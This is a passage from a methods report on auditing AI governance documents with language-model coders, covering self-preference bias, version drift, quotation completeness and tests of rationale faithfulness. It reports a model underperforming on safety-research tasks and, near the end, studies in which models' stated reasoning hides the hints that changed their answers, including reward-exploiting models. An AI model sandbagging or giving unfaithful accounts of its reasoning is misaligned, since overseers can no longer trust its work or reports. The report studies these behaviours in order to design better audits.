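A model may also favor text it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognizing their own output also showed a stronger preference for it. If a company drafts its framework with its own model and the same model codes it, this bias could favor the company even when its name is hidden.

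A model might also do worse work because of what the audit is about. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research, although OpenAI did not test the coding of documents.

An auditor can test for developer preference directly by changing only the company's name in a framework and having the model score it again, though the model may still recognize a well-known framework from its terminology. A second check compares scores from two rival developers' models. If Claude scores Anthropic's framework 5 points higher than GPT does, Claude may just score every company higher. But if the two models give the other companies the same scores, one of them is probably treating Anthropic differently, and a person should recode Anthropic's framework without seeing either score.

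## Repeating the same coding with a newer model version

An auditor who repeats an audit every year will eventually have to use a different model. Version drift is a change in codes caused by switching models while the documents and codebook stay the same. It adds to the run-to-run variation of a single model and is harder to notice, because each year's codes can look reasonable on their own.

### How the model can change

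Providers sometimes change which model a name refers to. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that OpenAI silently updates its models whose names end in "latest". At Google, the name gemini-flash-latest referred to Gemini 3 Flash from January 21, 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 19. An auditor who used that name to code half a collection on May 18 and the other half on May 20 would have used two different models without changing the program.

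A provider can also retire a fixed version, and an auditor can upgrade because a newer model is cheaper or more accurate. The usual precautions help with only some of these events.

| Event | Fixed version name | Stored open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider changes the model behind a name | Usually prevents it | Prevents it |
| Provider retires a version | Does not prevent it | Prevents it |
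| Auditor upgrades by choice | Records when it happened | Keeps the old model available for comparison |

Requesting a model by a fixed name does not always return the same model. In May 2025, Google pointed the dated name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 at a newer model, about a month after releasing the original. In October 2026, it began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Redirecting requests keeps an app running, but an auditor would be better off with an error message. Google's cloud platform typically does return an error for a retired model, according to the company's *Model versions*. Intermediaries can redirect requests too. When James asked the web-hosting company Vercel how it could still sell access to Gemini 3 Pro, in *Does Vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, Vercel replied that it had rerouted those requests to Gemini 3.1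 Pro to avoid downtime.

Some evidence also suggests that a provider changed a model without announcing it or changing the model's dated name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 that found an effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model. However, a fault in the experiment's software, such as a failure to read the answers, could also produce a result of exactly zero in every run. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because many providers do not fully document such changes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to log the model version, the settings and the time of each request.

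Storing an open-weight model is safer, but only if the auditor also controls the computer that runs it. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British manifestos by ideology, 100 times each. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to various hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. Using a single host would not have solved this, because for five of the models most of the variation arose within single hosts. The labels were perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware with the temperature set to 0. The labels from OpenRouter may have been more stable than the lowest figure suggests, because a sentence with a 1% chance of an odd label on each run has a 63% chance of getting at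 least one in 100 runs.

### How long models stay available

The main providers now retire models quickly enough to affect any audit that repeats yearly. The table shows recent and upcoming retirement dates. They come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

| Model | Notice | End of access | What happens to later requests |
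|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers them |
| GPT-5 and o3 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | They fail |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers them |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | They fail |

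Gemini 4 Argon will have been generally available for only two months. In September, Google said it would keep serving its 2.5 models "until further notice," and it gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro about six weeks later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice.

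These dates already affect published work. CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their model coder, and nobody can now rerun that coding through Anthropic's own service. Amazon and Google set separate dates for Claude models on some of their platforms, so access may last longer there. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models available again, but acknowledges that researchers can't use them for comparative studies in the meantime. Of the three models that Benoit and colleagues used to score party manifestos, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have already been retired, and GPT-4o will be retired in January.

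A newer model version may not accept the old settings. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic's recent models reject any temperature other than the default. An auditor who ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0 can't use that setting with its recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so repeating the coding on the new model means changing the temperature too.

### What happened when researchers repeated a task

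Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. One task was to classify 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite. An estimate of the share of primes based on GPT-4's answers would therefore have fallen to about 1%, although the numbers were the same.

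Most of GPT-4's drop came from how it responded to an instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed the instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version usually gave only the answer. Without the instruction, accuracy fell much less, from 60% to 51%. These models are long obsolete, and testing for primes is not content analysis, but an auditor's prompt that works well with one model version may likewise work differently with the next.

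Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated the same text-labeling tasks with the same models over several months. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the labels varied enough to change later statistical estimates and whether they were significant. The language models varied more between rounds than crowd workers did, except for a locally installed Llama model, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might have varied more. This is a fair objection to the claim that people are more stable than models, but an auditor whose chosen model gives different codes in March and June still has a problem.

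Later studies also found that outputs changed between model versions, though none used governance documents. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that ratings shifted significantly across three model updates, even on control items whose ratings should have stayed low. It also cites a test in which two versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of multiple-choice opinion questions. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 12 math tasks before and after an update, seven weeks apart. It classified seven correctly each time, but not the same seven. With only 12 tasks, ordinary run-to-run variation could explain this, but the result shows that accuracy can stay the same while individual codes change.

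It is hard to predict which codes an upgrade will change. Some changes can come from an incomplete codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that different models can make different judgments where the codebook gives no rule. It also finds that a revision based on one model's errors may not help another model in the same way, so rules that an auditor refined on the old version need testing again on the new one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found, using programming problems, that no universal signal predicts which samples a new version will handle worse. If the same holds for coding documents, the only reliable way to find the changed codes is to run both versions on the same texts.

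### How a better model can create a false trend

Suppose an auditor codes 1,000 passages from company frameworks each year for commitments to outside testing. In both years 300 passages contain one, so the true prevalence is 30%. The old version has a recall of 0.80 and wrongly marks 5% of the other passages. The new one has a recall of 0.95 and wrongly marks 10%. If $p$ is the true prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of other passages that the model wrongly marks, then

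$$\text{measured prevalence} = rp + f(1-p)$$

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments found, out of 300 | 240 | 285 |
| Other passages wrongly marked, out of 700 | 35 | 70 |
| Passages marked | 275 | 355 |
| Measured prevalence | 27.5% | 35.5% |
| Correct codes, out of 1,000 | 905 | 915 |
| Kappa with correct codes | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The auditor would report that commitments rose by eight percentage points, although no document changed. The new version has higher accuracy and kappa, but its prevalence estimate is further from the true value. The old version's missed commitments and false marks nearly cancelled out, so its estimate was only 2.5 points too low. The new version finds most of the commitments the old version missed but adds more false marks, so its estimate is 5.5 points too high.

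Drift can also hide a real change. If the true prevalence had fallen from 30% to about 21% when the auditor upgraded, the measured figure would have stayed at 27.5%.

The gap depends on how common the code is, so the auditor can't correct for it by subtracting eight points from every later figure. With these error rates, the gap is 5.3 points for a code with a true prevalence of 3% and 11 points for one with a true prevalence of 60%. Error rates also differ between codes, so a correction for "outside testing" may be wrong for "incident reporting."

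### Coding a fixed set of documents with both versions

The remedy is overlap coding, in which the old and new versions both code a fixed set of documents that people have also labeled. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing such a set at the start of a study and coding it again after each model change. The set should include documents from every year and extra examples of rare codes, since a random sample may contain almost none. The people who label the set should not see either version's codes.

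A simple first measure is the share of passages on which the versions differ. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines this as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the output of version $t$ for item $x$. In the example, $D$ must be at least 8%, and it would be about 17% if the two versions made their errors independently. A high value is not necessarily bad, because many of the changes may be corrections. The human labels show which ones are.

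The auditor should then compare recall, false marks and the share of passages marked, separately for each code. Checking kappa alone can miss a large change in measured prevalence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* includes a sample log in which a change in kappa of 0.03 passes and one of 0.08 is flagged. In the example, kappa rises by 0.04, which looks like a small improvement, but measured prevalence rises by eight points.

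The set also has to be large enough. If the two versions' errors are independent, an estimated gap of 8 points would have a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points with 200 randomly chosen passages and about ±2.5 points with 1,000. Counting the differences between versions needs no human labels, because an auditor can run the new version on every document that the old one has already coded and get an exact count. People need to label only a sample, to find out which version is right and how often both are wrong.

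Overlap coding is still possible after a retirement, as long as the auditor kept the old codes and the exact texts. The MIT and CSET team could run Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the documents that Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded and compare the results. The team can no longer use Anthropic to run the old model on new documents or test whether a different prompt would have changed its codes. An auditor who wants to do either would need to do so during the notice period.

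Once the auditor knows how the two versions' coding differs, it is usually best to recode the earlier years with the new version and republish the whole series. Jaworski and Sutton's series on AI risk in annual reports begins in 2020. If a 2027 update used a new model only for the latest reports, readers could mistake a change in the model's coding for a trend in the reports. Recoding takes little effort when the model does all the work, but much more in a study like that of Saeri and colleagues, where a person made the final decision on every company and risk.

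If recoding is impractical, the auditor should mark a break in the series and give the figures from both model versions for at least one year. In the example, a chart would show 27.5% and 35.5% for the same documents, and readers would know not to compare figures across the break.

Auditors can also cause breaks by changing the coding instructions while keeping the same model, as the MIT and CSET team reportedly did when it switched to a three-point scale. Overlap coding works here too, with auditors coding the same documents under the old and new instructions.

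### Whether a better model should simply replace the old one

Keeping a model that is worse at coding documents just for consistency can seem unreasonable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe measurement as a "maximization" problem, in which researchers should always seek the best measure of a concept, and they point out that a perfectly stable measure can still be wrong.

This argument is right for a single assessment. An auditor who checks whether one company's current framework meets a legal requirement does not need to compare the result with an earlier figure, and so should use the most accurate coder available. The auditor should still check against the human labels that the new model is better on the code in question, since a model that is better overall may be worse on some codes.

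However, a trend compares two measurements, and improving only one of them can make the comparison worse. A ranking has the same problem if the auditor upgrades the model partway through, because companies coded later may gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to their documents. Recoding everything with the new version avoids this if its errors are similar across years and companies. The auditor can also use the fixed set to check that, if it has enough documents from each year and company.

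## Tests of whether the quoted passages represent the document

To judge whether a new model's code is better than the old one's, an auditor will usually start with the passage quoted to support it. The quotation makes the code quick to check, but it also directs the auditor to text that favors the code. Even an accurate, relevant quotation can omit a sentence that reverses its meaning.

### Four questions about a quotation

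Suppose a company publishes a 20-page safety framework. Section 3 reads, "We will not deploy a model whose risk exceeds the High threshold." Section 9, under the heading "Administration," reads, "The Executive Committee may waive any requirement of this framework." A language model coding the document quotes Section 3 and records a binding commitment. It should have recorded a much weaker commitment, one that executives can waive.

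An auditor can ask four separate questions about the quotation.

| Question | How to answer it | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it verbatim? | Search the document for the exact words | Yes |
| Does it support the code? | Compare it with the codebook's definition | Yes, when read alone |
| Is it read in context? | Read the surrounding text, headings and definitions | It depends on how the framework defines "deploy" and "High" |
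| Does the document contain contrary passages that the coder left out? | Search the rest of the document | Yes, the waiver |

String matching can check whether quoted words appear in a document, but not whether they represent it accurately. Suppose a company's framework had read, "We considered a rule that we will not deploy a model above the threshold, but decided against it." The words "we will not deploy a model above the threshold" would pass the string match and seem to support coding the company as having this rule. A reader would need the full sentence to see that the company had rejected it.

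String matching also needs rules about what counts as a match. Converting a PDF to text can change spaces and hyphens, so programs usually ignore such differences. Accepting an ellipsis is riskier because the missing words may change the meaning. For example, "We will not deploy the model … in any market" could be a shortened form of "We will not deploy the model without the chief executive's approval in any market." *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced all 21 quotations in a sample back to the interview data, but the model had shortened some of them with ellipses.

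### How accurately models quote

Most recent models can copy text accurately when told to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions about four long clinical guidelines and back every claim with words copied exactly from the source. A program checked the wording, then another language model judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. The researchers had validated that model's judgments against people's. The table shows results for four of the models, as percentages of all the claims each one made.

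| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Every passage Claude Opus 5 quoted passed the check on wording, but the quotations fully supported fewer than two in five of its claims and partly supported nearly all the rest. The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read (last column), so the main problem was that it quoted too little. The same failure would matter in an audit whenever a code has several parts. For example, if a code requires external testing before deployment, a sentence in which a company promises testing supports only part of it.

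The judging model was given only the question, the claim and the quotations. The results therefore cover the first two of the four questions, and a claim could count as fully supported even if the guideline listed an exception on another page.

Models copy less reliably when the prompt doesn't explicitly require it. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on only ten transcripts, using a prompt that asked for concerns drawn from a parent's own words but didn't say that quotations had to be exact. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations were verbatim, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation, compared with 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) found that 27% of one system's supposed excerpts were summaries. An auditor can easily deal with most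 of these problems by requiring exact copying and automatically rejecting any quotation that fails a string match against the document.

### How a qualification gets left out

Many pipelines begin with a keyword filter, which can remove the waiver in Section 9 before the model codes it because the waiver contains neither "AI" nor "risk." Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge that their filter misses companies that write about "intelligent systems" without naming AI. Their validation passages had all passed the filter, so the recall of 0.97 for the risk code doesn't account for relevant passages the filter removed. If the filter let through 80% of the relevant passages, recall for the whole pipeline would be 0.80 × 0.97, or about 78%.

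A fixed text window can also miss exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. Saeri and colleagues extracted up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) around each search term. A wider window would include an exception in the next paragraph, but not one ten pages later.

How much a lost passage matters depends on what the code records. If the code is "mentions an AI risk," one good passage is enough to justify it, whatever the rest of the document says, so losing a passage can only cause a missed code. Losing a passage can also create a false code when coding commitments, because the lost passage may have cancelled the commitment. The company and annual-report pipelines mainly coded mentions, and the human reviewer in the company study could also consult the original documents. An auditor who reused either pipeline to code commitments would therefore face a risk of false codes that the original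 studies mostly avoided.

Some pipelines instead use retrieval, which splits a document into pieces and sends the model only those most similar to a query. If a framework repeats its promise in four places, as Amazon's does, those passages could fill most of the top five results for the query "commitment not to deploy," leaving out the waiver. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that even when each piece is a complete article of a law, retrieval can miss definitions, exceptions and cross-references in other articles. *CA-RAG* (2026) found that, in practice, retrieval based only on relevance often failed to recover obligations, such as audit requirements, whose evidence was spread over several sections of a policy.

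Models can also overlook text they receive. On word- and paragraph-level tasks in *MGAL* (2026), a test of how models handle long inputs, accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the document. But on a task about missing sentences, most models did best in the middle, apparently by relying on surface clues. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a problem inside about 8,000 tokens of other text. One model solved only 4% of the problems placed in the middle. When a copy of the problem was added at the end, all nine models came within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Noticing a waiver while coding is a different task, so these figures do not predict how often a model would miss one, but they are a good reason to test whether a qualification's position affects the code.

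Finally, the prompt may discourage the model from reporting everything it finds. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted legal issues from court judgments. More than 94% of the issues it listed were correct, but it found only 70% to 82% of those that human annotators had identified. The researchers had asked for the "one or two" main issues, accepting more omissions in return for fewer false entries. That is reasonable for a summary but dangerous for an audit, because an omitted passage may contain an exception to a rule the model reports.

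### Sending the whole document

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI policies give people a way to learn about, challenge and correct decisions made with AI. They used 49 documents from 19 US states, the longest about 62,000 tokens. Each fitted into a single request, so GPT-5.4 received every document in full, without filters, windows or retrieval.

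| Cause of omission | Windowed pipeline | Whole-document pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A keyword filter removes the qualification | Possible | Avoided |
| The qualification is outside the window | Possible | Avoided |
| The model overlooks it in a long input | Less likely | More likely |
| The prompt calls only for evidence in favor | Possible | Possible |

The last row applied to this study. The prompt was to extract "direct quotes from the document that demonstrate this code," and it did not mention text that counted against the code, so a model could have followed the instructions and left out every exception. A researcher then checked that each quotation was in the document and supported its code, which answers the first two of the four questions.

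Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge that "coding cannot show that a decisive provision was not missed," so people also read the most important documents for scope, exceptions and any provision on notice, challenge or correction. North Carolina's Responsible Use of AI Framework shows why this was necessary. It states that agencies "shall provide notice" to people whom their use of AI may affect, but also that it creates no enforceable right. The first passage supports the code "agencies have a duty to notify people," but only a coder who had also read the disclaimer would know not to add "people have a right to notice."

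The researchers also checked context outside the documents. For example, North Carolina's House Bill 934 would let victims of certain deepfakes sue. A quotation from it could be exact, relevant and complete, but the bill was still in committee in September 2026, so it gave nobody the right to sue. They took each bill's status from the legislature's records and based all their claims about legal force on the human reading.

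Gaikwad and colleagues tested for missed codes only at the level of broad components. Two researchers coded 10 random documents for the framework's five components, such as formal rules and ways to seek correction, and the model's codes matched 97% of their 100 decisions. The reported kappa of 0.81 implies that about nine in ten decisions gave the same answer, probably that the component was present. A model could code every component correctly and still miss every waiver. Gaikwad and colleagues note that measuring recall exhaustively would need a separate test.

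Contracts provide better evidence of how often models miss text when given the whole document. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models complete contracts of up to 301,000 characters and asked about 41 kinds of clause. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training had marked the correct passages. When a contract contained a relevant clause, four commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrongly answered "no related clause" only 1% to 7% of the time.

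Incomplete quotation was much more common. The published scores imply that the four models reproduced the full marked passage in only 62% to 71% of these cases. In another 22% to 35%, they quoted text that did not cover all of it. Some of these failures were probably harmless, because omitting a few words could count as a failure. But an incomplete quotation is harder to catch than a missing one, because the reader has some evidence and may not look for the rest. Zhang and colleagues' results for 2026 models suggest that quoting too little is still common, though newer models may do better than these four.

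### Five agents and 694 university policies

A study from November 2026 used a stronger model and much more checking. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 documents in which 101 US universities set out what students may do with generative AI. Two researchers annotated 150 of them and identified nine recurring rules, such as "disclose when you used an AI tool." Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then coded the whole collection:

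1. Three annotators independently read every document and extracted each passage that expressed a rule, with a reason for the code.
2. A verifier checked that each excerpt was in the document and met the rule's definition, and returned failures to the annotator.
3. An adjudicator compared the three accepted sets and resolved their differences by going back to the text.

The agents produced 11,017 excerpts with 11,211 codes. One researcher checked 320 of the excerpts, each shown within the full policy, to see whether they supported their codes and whether the codes still fit in context. The researcher found that 11 of the 342 codes on these excerpts were wrong and that the agents had missed three others. Mehreen and colleagues report an F1 of 97.9%.

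Precision is sound, at 331 out of 342, or 97%. Recall, the other component of F1, reflects three missing codes, all of which belonged on excerpts that the agents had already extracted. The sample could not include a passage that no agent extracted, so the F1 score does not show that the agents found nearly everything.

About 10,850 of the 11,211 codes are probably correct. If the agents missed 600 statements of the rules in the documents, recall would be about 95%, and if they missed 3,600, it would be about 75%. The researcher would have seen the same 320 excerpts in both cases. Mehreen and colleagues state that they did not evaluate missed excerpts, and they expect that using several agents reduced the problem.

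Using several annotators probably reduced the number of missed passages, because the adjudicator could keep a passage that only one annotator had found. The verifier could reject a bad excerpt, but it judged only what the annotators submitted, so it could not add passages they had all missed. All five agents also used the same model, codebook and examples, which makes them likely to miss the same passages.

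Missed passages would affect some findings more than others. The agents found the rule about checking with an instructor at all 101 universities, with about 25 excerpts per university, so missing a few would not change that count. They found the rule that passing off AI text as one's own is dishonest at only 77 universities, with about four excerpts each. Some of the other 24 may have the same rule in a passage the agents missed.

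Mehreen and colleagues considered it too expensive to annotate enough complete documents to measure omissions. But even a small sample would have been informative, since the agents found about 16 excerpts per document and 30 documents would therefore contain roughly 500. The 150 documents that people had already annotated were unsuitable for this test because the agents had received 432 examples from them. Reading the 20 documents in which the agents found no rules would have been a useful start and even less work. The collection was supposed to include only documents that set boundaries for students, so each of the 20 was either included by mistake, sets a boundary outside the nine rules, or contains a rule the agents missed.

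### Searching for contrary passages

The simplest remedy is to search separately for evidence against each code. After the first coding, the auditor gives a model the whole document, the code and its supporting passage, and asks it to find everything that would weaken or reverse the code. The instructions should name the usual forms of qualification, including exceptions, waivers, definitions, conditions, start dates and clauses that let the author amend the document. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which deals with legal documents for business transactions, includes a similar prompt that requires the model to treat an amendment as overriding the original text, follow cross-references and report when a linked clause is missing from the extract.

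This search should return the waiver in Section 9 of the invented framework. A person can then decide whether the waiver changes the code, and the published record can include both passages so that readers can judge.

Searching this broadly produces false alarms. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tuned an older and much smaller language model to find as many relevant contract passages as possible. It found 82% of them, but returned about 14 candidates for each relevant passage it found. A current model should need fewer candidates, and false alarms are less serious here than missed passages. For the same reason, *Thomson* (2026) scores one contract-review test mainly on recall. But a model that highlighted an entire document would have perfect recall, as *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) points out, so an auditor should also measure how much text the search returns.

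Auditors can test the search without human labels by planting qualifications in a document and checking whether the search finds them. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses this design with 16 contradictions in four long documents. For example, one section caps a company's liability and a distant section removes the cap for data breaches. The paper also uses versions without the contradictions to measure false alarms. An auditor could insert a waiver at the beginning, middle or end of different copies of a framework, then count how often the search finds it in each position and how often the search reports one in the original. Good results are necessary but not sufficient, because real qualifications may be subtler than planted ones.

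### Reading whole documents blind

A second search by a model can miss the same passages as the first coding. To estimate how many passages are missing, people need to read complete documents without seeing the model's codes or quotations. Otherwise, a reader who has already seen a promise quoted from Section 3, for example, may skim the section on administration.

The auditor should sample whole documents instead of excerpts, and include some in which the model found nothing. Readers mark every relevant passage, whether it supports or contradicts a code, and the auditor calculates the model's recall separately for commitments and qualifications.

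This estimate depends on how thorough the readers are. On the same set of court judgments in *From Judgments to Issues*, the model found 60% of one annotator's issues but 76% of another's, because the first annotator had listed more. Two independent readers are therefore better than one. The auditor should compare the model's findings with everything that either reader found and both accept on review.

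A small sample cannot rule out rare omissions. If readers check 30 random documents and find no missed qualifications, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of all the documents have one. But many audits are small enough for readers to check every document. The twelve company frameworks that SaferAI scored total little more than 100 pages, so one person could read them all for waivers and exceptions in a day or two.

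## Tests of whether the stated reasons explain the code

Reading a whole framework can show whether a code fits the text, but not why the model assigned it. The rationale the model gives may be wrong. A rationale is plausible if it persuades a reader who compares it with the text and the codebook, and faithful if it reflects what determined the code.

The difference matters because a company that contests its grade will respond to the stated reason. Suppose a model gives a company 25% for its policy on putting development on hold, and the stated reason is that the company promises only to withhold deployment. (SaferAI's researchers gave this reason for Amazon's score.) The company adds a promise to halt development and asks for a new score. If the stated reason was faithful, the score should rise. But if the prompt included last year's grade and the model was following that grade, the score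 may stay at 25% with a new and equally plausible reason. The company would then have no way to find out what would raise its score.

Asking people to rate rationales measures plausibility. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025), for example, three annotators rated rationales from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, fit with the task and plausibility. A rationale could get full marks on all three even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose the category. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to change something and see whether the code changes too.

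### Three changes to one clause

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "The company must obtain an independent evaluation before it deploys a frontier model." A model codes this as a binding commitment to outside testing, and its rationale is that the company "must" obtain an evaluation. An auditor can test the rationale in three ways.

| Test | Change | What should happen if the rationale is faithful |
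|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the sentence | The code changes to "no commitment" |
| Reversal | Replace "must" with "may" | The code changes to "optional" |
| Hidden cue | Add "Grade in last year's audit: D" to the prompt | The code stays the same, or the rationale mentions the grade |

Before any of these tests, the auditor should have the model code the unaltered document several times to see how often the code changes when the text does not. The auditor should then use a new session for each altered version, so that the model cannot see its earlier answer.

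### Deleting the cited passage

If the model assigns the same code after the auditor deletes the cited sentence, that sentence may have made no difference, or the document may state the commitment more than once. Deleting one of Amazon's four promises not to deploy, for instance, would leave three. The auditor should therefore delete the passages that state the commitment one at a time and then all together. If the model still reports a binding commitment with all of them gone, it is relying on something else, perhaps on what it learned about the company in training.

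A changed code can also mislead, because deleting the cited sentence may change the code just by making a later reference to "this evaluation" unclear. Deleting uncited passages of similar length gives a baseline for this kind of disruption. Deletion can't test a code that records an absence, because there is no passage to remove. The auditor can instead insert a sentence that meets the definition and check whether the code changes.

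*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to governance coding. Nine open-weight language models scored the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 in 1,230 segments of mathematics lessons. In a separate request, each model picked the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers deleted these one by one and had the model rescore the segment after each deletion.

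Deleting a chosen sentence lowered the score by an average of 0.003 to 0.039 points, depending on the model. For Qwen3 235B, the most affected model, ten deletions lowered it by only about 0.4 points in total. Random deletions had almost no effect on the three models tested this way, so the chosen sentences did matter slightly more than others. Bueno and colleagues conclude that such rationales are unreliable explanations of a score.

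The small averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Deleting an example of good feedback should lower the score, while deleting an example of bad feedback should raise it, and the two effects cancel in an average. Some segments had more than 200 sentences, so the remaining text may often have supported the same score. The models were also poor at the task. The best had an average error of 1.02 points, which is worse than the 0.96 from giving every segment the median score.

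An auditor can also ignore the model's stated reasons and rerun the model with each section of a framework deleted in turn. For a framework with 20 sections, this would take 20 extra runs and show which sections change the code when deleted alone. It would miss a commitment that appears in two sections, unless the auditor also deleted sections in pairs.

Researchers can also delete rules from the codebook. Perez used the models' stated reasons to count the incidents that depended on the deepfake rule, so the count is only as reliable as those reasons. Removing the rule and coding the incidents again would measure the rule's effect directly.

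### Reversing the deciding word

Replacing "must" with "may" changes the document less than deleting a sentence, and it tests a more specific claim. If the rationale depends on "must," this edit should change the code from binding to optional. As a control, the auditor can replace "must" with "is required to," which should not change the code.

Legal wording makes this test easy to get wrong. Changing "must not deploy" to "may not deploy" does not reverse the duty, because both phrases can prohibit deployment. "Need not refrain from deploying" would reverse it, but is so unnatural that the model might react to the phrasing. A positive duty is usually a better choice. The auditor also has to change every other statement of the same duty. If Section 7 still refers to "the required evaluation," the altered framework contradicts itself, and either code is defensible.

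A model can pass this test even if its rationale is incomplete. The word "must" and the company's reputation may both have affected the code, and reversing the word shows only the word's effect. The model may also be applying a crude rule that any "must" binds the company. To check for this, the auditor can add a sentence such as "Users must be over 18" to a framework with no binding commitments and see whether the code changes.

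### Adding an irrelevant cue

Hidden-cue experiments are the oldest of these tests. The auditor leaves the document unchanged but adds information that should not affect the code, such as another company's name or an earlier grade. If the code changes and the rationale still discusses only the clause, the rationale has left out something that affected the code.

Turpin and colleagues established the method for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the features. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the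 time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of written hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one, about a third of the answers given with such hints. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

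| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question data contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

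Claude Sonnet 4's overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, and rates across models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models with more active parameters were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hints. Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint that they had given the same answer before, which is the hint most like an earlier grade in an audit prompt. An auditor who includes last year's codes in the prompt for consistency may therefore influence this year's codes, often without the rationales mentioning it.

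Measuring faithfulness is itself a coding task with the usual reliability problems, and these percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of hints in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition, and that the model may also have changed. The two methods in the table also differ by 43 percentage points for the professor's opinion, probably because a keyword search counts passing mentions.

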